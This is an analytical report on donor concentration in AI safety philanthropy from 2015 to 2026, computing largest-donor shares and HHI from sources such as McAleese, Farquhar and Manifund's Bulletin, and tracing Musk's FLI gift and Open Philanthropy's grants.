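# How the largest donors' share of AI safety philanthropy changed, 2015 to 2026

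## How a donor's share of AI safety funding is measured

The field of AI safety tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Governments and AI companies fund some of the work, and private donors fund much of the rest. Donors pay for technical research, tests of what new AI models can do, policy work and training for people who want to enter the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave examples in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It had supported Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep an AI system safe even if the system tries to subvert its controls; Cybench, a Stanford benchmark used to test models for hacking ability; think tanks such as RAND; and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people.

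A few wealthy donors supply most of this money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Open Philanthropy's funding through their foundation, Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began making grants in 2019. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, until the exchange went bankrupt that November. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, has made grants out of a few very large gifts. Other donors have become more important since 2023, and many of them give through advisers such as Longview Philanthropy.

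Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in 2025 that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and gave reasons to think this was a problem. When one funder provides much of the money, the work it overlooks can go underfunded across the field. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to increase its spending on technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller multi-donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), had been active there in the meantime. Many of its grantees also want no more than a minority of their income to come from any one source, and a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. The essay *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* discusses the counterargument that AI safety arguably already has a diverse set of funders, including Longview, SFF, AISTOF and the Astralis Foundation.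 The strength of that counterargument depends on how much those funders give compared with the largest one, and the published figures for this differ widely.

### Three measures

Suppose that *n* donors give money to AI safety in a year. Call their amounts g₁, g₂, … gₙ, from the largest to the smallest, and call the total G. Each donor's percentage share is then sᵢ = 100 × gᵢ / G, and three measures of concentration follow from it:

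- Largest-donor share = s₁
- Two-donor share = s₁ + s₂
- Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. Applied to donors, the index is 10,000 when one donor gives everything and 10,000/*n* when *n* donors give equal amounts. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. For example, an HHI of 5,000 corresponds to two equal donors.

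The largest-donor share is the easiest of the three measures to understand, but it does not reflect how the rest of the money is divided among other donors. If one donor gives 57% and a single other donor gives the remaining 43%, the HHI is about 5,100. If the 43% comes from hundreds of small donors, the HHI is close to 3,250. A grantee that loses the main donor's support has only one other donor to ask in the first case, but hundreds in the second.

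### One year's grants, two answers

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed public count for a single year, 2024. He used funders' grant records to count $111.2m from nine sources. One was the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that ran a grant programme on the safety of machine learning systems. Others were Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10m OpenAI programme, and the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The count also includes the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants, mostly to individuals, with money from many donors, and Manifund, a website where donors choose among public proposals.

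The table shows the calculation twice, once for all nine lines and once without the three that include government or company money. The dollar amounts come from McAleese, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Funder, 2024 | $m | Share of all nine lines (%) | Share squared | Share without government and company lines (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 57.2 | 3,271 | 72.0 | 5,188 |
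| SFF | 13.2 | 11.9 | 141 | 14.9 | 223 |
| NSF | 10.0 | 9.0 | 81 | – | – |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | 8.9 | 79 | – | – |
| FLI | 5.0 | 4.5 | 20 | 5.7 | 32 |
| LTFF | 4.0 | 3.6 | 13 | 4.5 | 21 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | 2.7 | 7 | – | – |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total | 111.2 | 100 | 3,615 | 100 (of $88.3m) | 5,468 |

On the full list, Open Philanthropy's share is 57%, the two-donor share is 69% and the HHI is about 3,600, equivalent to 2.8 equal donors. With the three lines removed, the total falls to $88.3m, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 72%, the two-donor share to 87% and the HHI to about 5,500, equivalent to 1.8 equal donors. Both calculations include the same grants, but the 57% is a share of all funding for AI safety work outside the companies' own laboratories, while the 72% is a share of philanthropy alone. Readers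 can't tell which is meant if either figure is quoted without its denominator.

The HHI mostly reflects the largest donor's share, because Open Philanthropy's squared share makes up 90% of the index on the full list and 95% on the shorter one. The index is more informative in years with a second or third large donor.

Some of the nine amounts are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. FLI had not yet published a list of grants for the year, so McAleese estimated its figure from the grant programmes it had announced. The "other" amount is a round guess. Doubling the FLI amount would lower Open Philanthropy's share of the full list by about two and a half percentage points, much less than the fifteen-point difference between the two columns.

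### Four counting choices

Anyone compiling these figures has to make several decisions, including the one to leave out government and company money. Four others can raise or lower a donor's share even if no donor changes its giving.

Estimates of a donor's share differ most because compilers count different work as AI safety. McAleese counts research on the risks of very advanced AI, especially existential risk, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. His 2024 table also omits the safety teams inside AI companies. In a rough model for 2023, he estimated that four companies spent $32m a year on such teams, with a range of $19m to $54m. Adding that $32m to his 2024 total would lower Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 44% (calculated for this report). Funds that support several causes raise the same problem. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of the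 money SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, so counting all of it as AI safety would overstate the fund's AI safety funding by about a sixth.

Large grants often run for several years, so a donor's share in any one year depends on whether grants are counted when they are committed or when they are paid. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, reports a $68m renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Counting by commitment adds $68m to one year and nothing to the next two, while counting by payment adds about $22.7m to each of the three if the instalments are equal. McAleese attributed the swings in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to the same effect, citing an $11m grant in 2021 that covered five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.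 Most published counts follow commitments, since funders announce those, so the yearly totals of a donor who makes a few very large grants will rise and fall sharply even while its grantees receive a steady income.

A third difficulty is that most tables list funds rather than donors. For years this hardly mattered for SFF, because nearly all of its money came from Tallinn. But Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in SFF's main 2026 grant round, Tallinn paid for $34.10m of the recommended grants and Moskovitz for $29.03m. A table by fund would credit all $63.13m to SFF, even though 46% of it came from Moskovitz, who was already the largest donor (arithmetic). The effect is smaller for the LTFF, which got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If the same proportion held in 2024, crediting that money to Open Philanthropy would raise its share of McAleese's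 full list from 57% to 59% (arithmetic).

Counting a pooled fund as one donor creates the opposite error, making the field look more concentrated than it is. Longview advises many separate donors, and Astralis reports well over a dozen, none of them dominant. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* describes a related problem in global health, where GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is less of an independent counterweight to Coefficient Giving than it appears because Coefficient Giving has given it around $1bn to allocate.

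Regranting, where one fund passes money to another that picks the final recipients, can also cause double counting. McAleese dealt with this by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from its total. Manifund leaves such overlaps in its table but warns readers about them, and judges that they do not change the overall picture.

Some grants appear on public lists late or not at all. As of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's grants database lacked three awards that the organisation had itself announced: $160m to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70m to Redwood Research; and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total at least $240m, about as much as the $240.6m the database showed for all of the year's grants from Coefficient's main AI fund. Someone who relied on the database would therefore understate the largest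 donor's share. Data on smaller donors is also incomplete. AISTOF publishes no yearly figures, and commenters on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a yearly series of grants from funders in the effective altruism movement, noted that it has no data from Longview or from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. These gaps have the opposite effect, making the best-documented funder look more dominant than it is.

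### How far the 2024 share can move

These choices can make a large difference to a donor's total. McAleese counted $63.6m from Open Philanthropy for 2024, but Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, later stated that it had committed $168m that year across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The difference, $104.4m, is more than twice what all the other funders in McAleese's table gave together. Part of it must come from scope, since security and fieldbuilding extend beyond McAleese's definition. Unpublished grants and differences in how grants are dated may explain some of the rest, but neither source gives a breakdown.

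The next table shows what happens to Open Philanthropy's 2024 share under different counts. All the percentages are arithmetic.

| Count for 2024 | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Total ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, all nine lines | 63.6 | 111.2 | 57% |
| The same, without government and company lines | 63.6 | 88.3 | 72% |
| All nine lines plus company safety teams | 63.6 | 143.2 | 44% |
| All nine lines, with Open Philanthropy's own figure | 168 | 215.6 | 78% |
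| All nine lines, with Open Philanthropy's and SFF's own figures | 168 | 243.4 | 69% |
| Open Philanthropy's own figure against its implied total for the field | 168 | 450–750 | 22–37% |

These rows are not equally reliable. The 78% is probably too high because it counts one funder's grants broadly and the others' narrowly. For SFF in 2024, McAleese lists $13.2m in AI safety grants and $19.86m in grants for all causes, while the chart on SFF's own website, which Manifund cites, shows $41m. Using the $41m brings the share back to 69%, although that figure includes causes other than AI.

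The bottom row is based on a remark in the 2025 article. Coefficient Giving put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9bn to $15bn in 2023 and estimated that this was about twenty times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by twenty gives $450m to $750m for AI safety and security, at least four times McAleese's total. The resulting share is weak evidence, because the article doesn't name the donors behind the estimate and "about twenty" is imprecise. The share may also be too low, because the $168m used as the numerator is for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding and might not include all of the organisation's grants for AI policy. Still, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety at the time, so it was well placed to know of giving that appears in no database. If its estimate was even roughly right, lists compiled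 from public grants miss a large part of the funding.

The ranking of donors is more reliable than estimates of their shares. Open Philanthropy gave nearly five times as much as SFF by McAleese's count, and about four times as much by the two funders' own figures. It was clearly the largest donor in 2024, but its share is uncertain by tens of percentage points.

### The sources and the breaks between them

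The published figures for 2014 to 2026 come from several successive sources, each with its own definition of funding. For 2014 to 2017, the main source is Sebastian Farquhar's survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism. It adds up the budgets of organisations working on AI safety, so it measures what recipients planned to spend. This can differ from what donors gave, because an organisation can spend its savings or save a grant for later. Calculating a donor's share from these budgets also requires a separate record of who funded them.

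For his count, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, McAleese took the grant records of Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and other funds, classified the grants and summed them by year. His series is the best available for comparing years up to 2024, because one person applied one definition throughout. However, it is narrow in scope and relies on what funders chose to publish. The yearly chart in the 2023 version covered only the main funds connected with effective altruism, so he warned that it was probably an underestimate.

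The most complete source for 2025 and 2026 is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a table of what 13 funders gave in 2025 and were expected to give in 2026. Manifund first published it in the summer of 2026 and has kept revising it. Manifund calls the numbers rough and often "best guesses based on public info", and the revisions support that description. In the July edition, the compilers estimated a full-year figure of about $350m for Longview by doubling the increase in the running total on its website, which had gone from $89m at the end of 2025 to $266m in June. By November they had replaced this estimate with $200m, a target from Longview's hiring materials, which cut the table's expected giving by about $150m with no sign that any donor had changed plans.

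Figures for past years also change. Coefficient Giving has a second fund, for global catastrophic risks more broadly, which Manifund includes in its AI safety total. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the total listed for that fund's 2025 grants fell from $97.0m to $85.0m. Manifund inferred that Coefficient Giving re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding them. A share calculated from this database therefore needs a download date.

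Switching from McAleese's figures to the *Bulletin*'s is the most misleading change of source in the record. It makes Open Philanthropy's giving appear to rise more than sixfold, from $63.6m in 2024 to $409m in 2025. The organisation's own figures show an increase of about 110%, from $168m to $351m. That is a rise of $183m, so nearly half of the apparent $345m increase comes from the change of source (arithmetic). Comparing shares across the two sources is also misleading. The *Bulletin*'s rows for 2025 give Coefficient Giving about 72% (arithmetic), which is well above McAleese's 57% but the same as the share his table yields when only philanthropy is counted.

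Trace, a single public database of grants going back to 2003, could in principle remove these breaks. Manifund released it in August 2026. The post *Announcing Trace* reported that it contained $2.8bn of AI safety funding, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Users can sort the grants by funder or cause and download all of them. The records come from the websites of funders such as Coefficient Giving, SFF and FLI, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's site, American tax filings, and an older list of donations by Vipul Naik. Naik asked Manifund to caution that his data are preliminary and not fully vetted.

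Neither the announcement nor Manifund's description of the data gives yearly totals by funder, so a series of largest-donor shares would still have to be compiled from the Trace download. Manifund uses an AI system to sort most grants by cause and warns that the labels may be wrong. Errors could distort the AI safety total, because the data also contain grants for animal welfare and other causes. SFF's grants and Tallinn's personal donations come from separate lists, and a compiler would have to check that no gift appears in both. Where a funder publishes nothing, Manifund enters its own estimate and marks it as one. Trace has $47m for AISTOF, of which itemised grants make up 9%. Such estimates are probably better than leaving the donor out, which would count its giving as zero, but they are mostly for newer and less open funders, and the largest-donor share for recent years depends on those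 amounts.

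## From a few small donors to the Future of Life Institute's grants, 2014 to 2016

In 2014, two organisations did almost all AI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, did technical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford worked mainly on long-term strategy. Together they spent $1.75m, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar's survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Farquhar found that by 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes and total spending had reached $6.56m.

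The table gives his estimates in millions of dollars. The last row is arithmetic.

| Spending on | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
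| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Total without companies | 1.75 | 2.58 | 4.96 | 6.99 |

Farquhar counted budgets rather than gifts, so his totals include spending on safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. He estimated roughly how much time those researchers spent on safety and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year. Most of that work was not paid for by donors, so a donor's share of philanthropy has to be calculated from the last row.

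Farquhar wrote in the survey that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the figures in his table work out to 61%. He also published two forecasts for 2017, $9.09m in the table and $10.5m in a chart. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran rationality training for people in the field. He left CFAR out of the table because its 2017 finances were not yet public, but for the chart he assumed that it would spend $1m. He didn't explain the remaining $0.4m in his notes. He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess".

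Farquhar's treatment of grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) affects the donor shares most. FLI chose its first grantees in July 2015, but university bureaucracy usually delays grant money by months. He therefore assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. On that schedule, the first FLI round added about $2.5m to spending in 2016. Spending outside companies rose by $2.4m that year, so the round accounts for roughly all of the rise (arithmetic).

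### MIRI's early donors

Before the FLI grants, MIRI and FHI raised most of the field's income. MIRI accounted for 54% of the spending in 2014 and FHI for 46%, so a donor who supported only one of them could have paid for at most about 54% of the year's work. The largest donor's actual share for 2014 is unknown because Farquhar doesn't break down either institute's income.

The *Timeline of AI safety* names Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, as key funders in the years up to 2012. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, gives totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn. These are lifetime totals that include any matching funds the gifts attracted, and the list does not date the gifts, so they can't be used to calculate either donor's share for 2014 or 2015.

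An older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Tallinn at $1,085,447, so a third of his current total came later. It also ranks everyone who had given "since 2015" by lifetime total. The Thiel Foundation would have come third in that group but isn't in it, so Thiel's gifts to MIRI probably ended in or before 2015. That roughly fits the *Timeline of AI safety*, where 2015 appears to be the last year he gave to the field. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the date of his large donation among the questions it can't yet answer.

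MIRI also had many small supporters. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that its summer 2015 fundraiser, the biggest it had run, raised $631,957 from 263 donors. That equals 38% of Farquhar's estimate of MIRI's spending that year (calculated from the two figures).

### Musk's gift and the first grant round

At the start of 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Tallinn, one of FLI's co-founders, was the conference's only funder. After the conference, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10m for a research programme (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The pledge was nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014 (arithmetic).

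FLI invited proposals, and about 300 applicants asked for a total of $105m. It announced 37 awards on 1 July 2015. Thirty-two went to research projects and ranged from $20,000 to $342,727, and four paid for conferences or education. The remaining award, the largest at $1.5m, went to Bostrom for a strategic research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

FLI has published different totals for the round. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1m, but the 37 amounts listed there add up to $6.70m. The web page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5m. FLI does not explain the difference, but it may have reduced some awards after recommending them. The calculations below use $6.70m, the only total that can be checked grant by grant.

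Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the round and described Musk's donation as the only other source of money. Subtracting its grant from $6.70m leaves about $5.52m for Musk, or 82% of the round. The higher and lower totals give 83% and 82%. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI kept the other $4m of Musk's pledge for later work.

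Open Philanthropy contributed because the first round could use no more than $6m of Musk's gift, and its staff thought FLI would have to reject promising proposals. They told FLI in May to expect at least $1m, then set the final amount at the review panel's meeting in late June, once they could see which projects depended on it. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off before it decided to contribute. FLI might still have funded some of them, but only by cutting other grants.

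### Musk's share of the money in 2015

The largest donor's share for 2015 depends on what other donors gave as well as on the FLI money. No record of those gifts exists for the whole field, so the estimates here use Farquhar's spending figures instead. MIRI spent $1.65m in 2015 and FHI spent $0.80m from sources other than FLI, a total of $2.45m.

**By commitment.** Musk's $5.52m in the first round is divided by the whole round plus the $2.45m:

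5.52 / (6.70 + 2.45) = 60%

Counting his full $10m pledge in 2015, along with Open Philanthropy's $1.19m, gives a higher share:

10.00 / (10.00 + 1.19 + 2.45) = 73%

**By Farquhar's schedule.** FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, so Musk's share is zero. A small exception is the Oxford-Cambridge centre, which Farquhar listed under FHI and which accounts for about $0.13m of that year's spending. If Musk paid for 82% of it, his share was:

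(0.82 × 0.13) / 2.58 = 4%

The same method gives a much larger share for 2016, when 37% of the round, or $2.48m, was spent:

(0.82 × 2.48) / 4.96 = 41%

Counting the money when FLI paid it out, as recorded in its accounts, gives an estimate between these extremes. FLI spent $2.9m in 2015, including about $2.58m (89%) on research grants. Most of those payments were first instalments on projects lasting two or three years. FLI could use only $2m of Musk's gift per year under its terms, so Open Philanthropy presumably covered much of the rest. The table compares all of the calculated results.

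| Method | Musk's money ($m) | All philanthropic money ($m) | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pledge, counted in 2015 | 10.00 | 13.64 | 73% |
| First round, counted in 2015 | 5.52 | 9.15 | 60% |
| FLI's payments in 2015 | 2.00 | 5.03 | 40% |
| Grantees' spending in 2015 | 0–0.11 | 2.58 | 0–4% |
| Grantees' spending in 2016 | 2.04 | 4.96 | 41% |

Musk appears either as the dominant donor in 2015 or as almost absent, depending only on which date is assigned to his gift. The 60% figure is better for comparison with later years, because most published counts also record money when it is committed, and the remaining $4m had no recipients yet. If Open Philanthropy was the second-largest donor, the top two donors gave 73% of the total. The HHI was between 3,800, if the other 27% came from many small donors, and 4,500, if it all came from one.

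The 60% is a rough estimate. Using FLI's other totals for the round gives a share between 59% and 62%. The $2.45m is less certain, because MIRI and FHI could have raised more than they spent, and some of FHI's income may have come from its university or from public grants. If the two institutes raised twice their budgets, Musk's share falls to 48%. The estimate also excludes CFAR, which spent $920,000 in 2015. Farquhar counted none of that year's spending as AI safety, but including all of it would lower Musk's share to about 55%. Musk would remain the largest donor by commitment in each case, since his part of the first round alone was more than twice the combined budgets of MIRI and FHI.

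These estimates all exclude anything Musk gave to OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015. Farquhar grouped OpenAI's safety researchers with those at companies and estimated their cost at $0.15m that year. Counting OpenAI's whole budget as AI safety would raise Musk's share, but most of that budget would fall outside Farquhar's definition.

### How far the field depended on Musk

Musk's gift made technical safety research at universities, a new part of the field, depend on one donor, but the older institutes still had other support. Farquhar recorded no spending on this research in 2014 or 2015 and $1.22m in 2016, most of which came through FLI. MIRI was the home institution for two grants in the round, totalling $299,310 over several years. Its budget for 2016 alone was $1.75m, so it would have lost little without Musk's money. FHI relied on the gift more, because the new strategy centre was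 a large addition to its work.

Some university researchers could also have continued without the grants. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy noted that many three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost, so these teams probably had other income. It thought the people or organisations in the effective altruism movement that received eight of the grants were fairly likely to have done similar work anyway, and that some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead. But it identified nine promising projects that probably would not have happened without the round. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements, but they suggest that the grants made some of the new work possible and subsidised the rest.

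The conditions on Musk's gift affected even projects that other donors also supported. FLI had to spread his money evenly over three years, which made it almost impossible to use the full budget if any project lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's contribution gave FLI more flexibility, and a member of its staff helped rearrange about ten budgets to fit the three-year limit. Even so, FLI had to issue most of its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

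Farquhar warned in early 2017 that the grants supporting FLI's teams and FHI would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff". But FLI had just announced a second round, and he thought other funding might be found in the meantime. Open Philanthropy had already made AI safety a focus area and, in 2016, given $5.5m to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That grant was about as large as Musk's entire contribution to the first FLI round.

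## Open Philanthropy becomes the dominant donor, 2016 to 2021

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. GiveWell identified promising grants for Good Ventures, and in 2014 the two organisations named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project. They also hoped to involve other funders in research and grantmaking, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2016 the Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger and his wife Kaitlyn had joined them. The project became a separate organisation in 2017, with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell as its executive director.

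Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, so the calculations below count its share of AI safety funding as the couple's.

### Why it chose AI risk

Open Philanthropy made AI risk one of its focus areas in 2016. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* bases this choice on the view that advances in AI could bring very large benefits, but that misuse, accidents or harmful effects on society could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. The organisation wanted to support technical research to make accidents less likely, and strategy and policy work to prepare society for major advances.

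Open Philanthropy was most concerned with what it called transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its work on AI was part of its giving based on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from late 2020, gives an example of what a donor might achieve. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its report helped persuade US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to start a government programme that had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy accepted that it might never fund anything as successful, but thought the stakes justified the risk.

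Open Philanthropy was more cautious about individual grants in AI governance, its term for the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It often could not tell whether a goal such as tighter regulation would make a catastrophe more or less likely. The post gives the example of a $1m grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Such doubts often led Open Philanthropy to give a goal low priority, which limited its spending on governance even though it had the money to spend more.

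### The grants

By September 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5m to work on AI risk. Almost all of it went to three recipients: $5.5m to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, $1.2m to FLI's first grant round, and $500,000 to MIRI. Open Philanthropy kept the MIRI grant small partly because it found the quality of MIRI's research hard to judge. It also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, since it had made few other grants in the field. A year later it awarded MIRI $3.75m over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017).

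The largest grant of 2017 went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* gives the amount as $30m, in three yearly payments of $10m. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was general AI research, so it is debatable how much of the $30m was AI safety funding.

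In 2019, Open Philanthropy made an even larger grant, giving $55m over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University that works on AI and other security risks. Open Philanthropy estimated that more than 90% of the grant supported AI governance.

Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a copy of the original grant record, lists a 2021 renewal for CHAI of $11,955,246 over five years. Open Philanthropy changed the amount in April 2024, which may be why McAleese's count, first published in 2023, gives it as $11m.

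Many other grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records $1,995,425 for the Oxford institute. A fellowship for machine learning researchers cost between $1m and $2.3m a year from 2019 to 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. In 2019, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $2,652,500 over two years. That December it gave $1,111,000 over three years for research led by Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The smallest of these grants was $32,000 in 2016 to AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017). Open Philanthropy later renewed it with $100,000 over two years.

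The table adds up 18 grants with known amounts. The third column counts each grant in the year it was awarded. The fourth spreads multi-year grants evenly over their terms, starting in the award year, and assumes that CHAI's first grant covered the five years until its renewal. The last column gives the best available figure for other donors.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's AI grants ($m) | Total by award year ($m) | Total by instalment ($m) | Other donors ($m) |
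|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI 5.5; MIRI 0.5; AI Impacts 0.03 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 2.5–5.0 |
| 2017 | OpenAI 30; MIRI 3.75; FHI 2.0; FLI 0.1 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| 2018 | AI Impacts 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.4 | no yearly figure |
| 2019 | CSET 55; MIRI 2.7; fellowship 2.3; Steinhardt 1.1 | 61.1 | 27.4 | no yearly figure |
| 2020 | Fellowship 2.3 | 2.3 | 16.1 | no yearly figure |
| 2021 | CHAI 12.0; fellowship 1.0; three small grants 0.4 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 35–40 |

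For 2016 and 2017, the last column uses Farquhar's estimates of spending outside companies. The lower 2016 figure excludes grantees' spending from FLI's first round, most of which was Musk's money from the year before. For 2021, the column combines Jaan Tallinn's giving of $15m to $20m, not all of which was for AI safety, with $19.6m in cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI, including one from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

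Open Philanthropy's totals are minimums, and the rows for 2018, 2020 and 2021 are far from complete. Its 2020 post lists, without amounts, every grant it had made at least partly for AI governance: four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. None of the 17 grants from 2020 is in the table. The number of grants also doesn't track the amount of money, since 2019 had the fewest governance grants of these years but the largest known commitment.

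The table could be missing almost half of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety before 2022. McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $307m by 2023, including $73m in 2022. That leaves at most $234m for earlier years, compared with $119m in the table, though some of the difference belongs to 2023.

The labels in Open Philanthropy's database also make its totals hard to reproduce. Tyler Maule, who compiled the original 2022 edition of *Historical EA funding data*, found that the AI risk label was nested inside a broader longtermism label and that downloads kept only one. A grant of more than $13m in March 2022 had both labels on the website but only "Longtermism" in the download. One reader who relied on the AI label concluded that Open Philanthropy had given just $1.8m to AI in the first eight months of that year.

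A recipient could also appear under different headings. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists Steinhardt's 2019 research grant under AI risk but a 2021 grant for a course he taught under forecasting. The course grant was only $53,983, but in the following month the database shows $8.0m for forecasting platforms and $0.4m in three AI grants. Counting forecasting as AI safety work would make that month's total much higher.

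### How multi-year grants create the peaks

If each grant is counted in the year it was awarded, Open Philanthropy's known grants fell from $35.8m in 2017 to $0.1m in 2018, then rose to $61.1m in 2019. If each instalment is counted in the year it was due, the totals are $14.4m, $12.4m and $27.4m. The missing grants would change both sets of totals, but the two methods would still assign some money to different years. For example, OpenAI was due $10m in 2018 from a grant awarded earlier, which counts towards 2018 only under the second method.

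The year 2017 is a good one for working out the effect on Open Philanthropy's share, because Farquhar's forecast of $6.99m provides a figure for the rest of the field. With every grant booked in full, the share is:

35.85 / (35.85 + 6.99) = 84%

Replacing OpenAI's $30m with its first instalment of $10m gives:

15.85 / (15.85 + 6.99) = 69%

Leaving out the OpenAI grant altogether gives:

5.85 / (5.85 + 6.99) = 46%

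The next table adds two further versions in which all multi-year grants are in instalments, including the one that CHAI received in 2016.

| Treatment of the 2017 grants | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other funding ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All booked in full | 35.85 | 6.99 | 84% |
| OpenAI in instalments | 15.85 | 6.99 | 69% |
| All multi-year grants in instalments | 14.45 | 6.99 | 67% |
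| OpenAI left out, the rest booked in full | 5.85 | 6.99 | 46% |
| OpenAI left out, the rest in instalments | 4.45 | 6.99 | 39% |

The HHI changes just as much. It is at least 7,000 when all grants are counted in full. Without OpenAI, it can't be higher than about 5,000, even if one other donor gave all the money that didn't come from Open Philanthropy.

A good reason to prefer the rows without OpenAI is that the $6.99m excludes all of OpenAI's spending, so adding Open Philanthropy's $30m while ignoring what Musk and others gave to OpenAI exaggerates Open Philanthropy's share. But Open Philanthropy made the grant to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, so leaving out all of it probably understates that share. A fair figure for 2017 lies between 46% and 84%.

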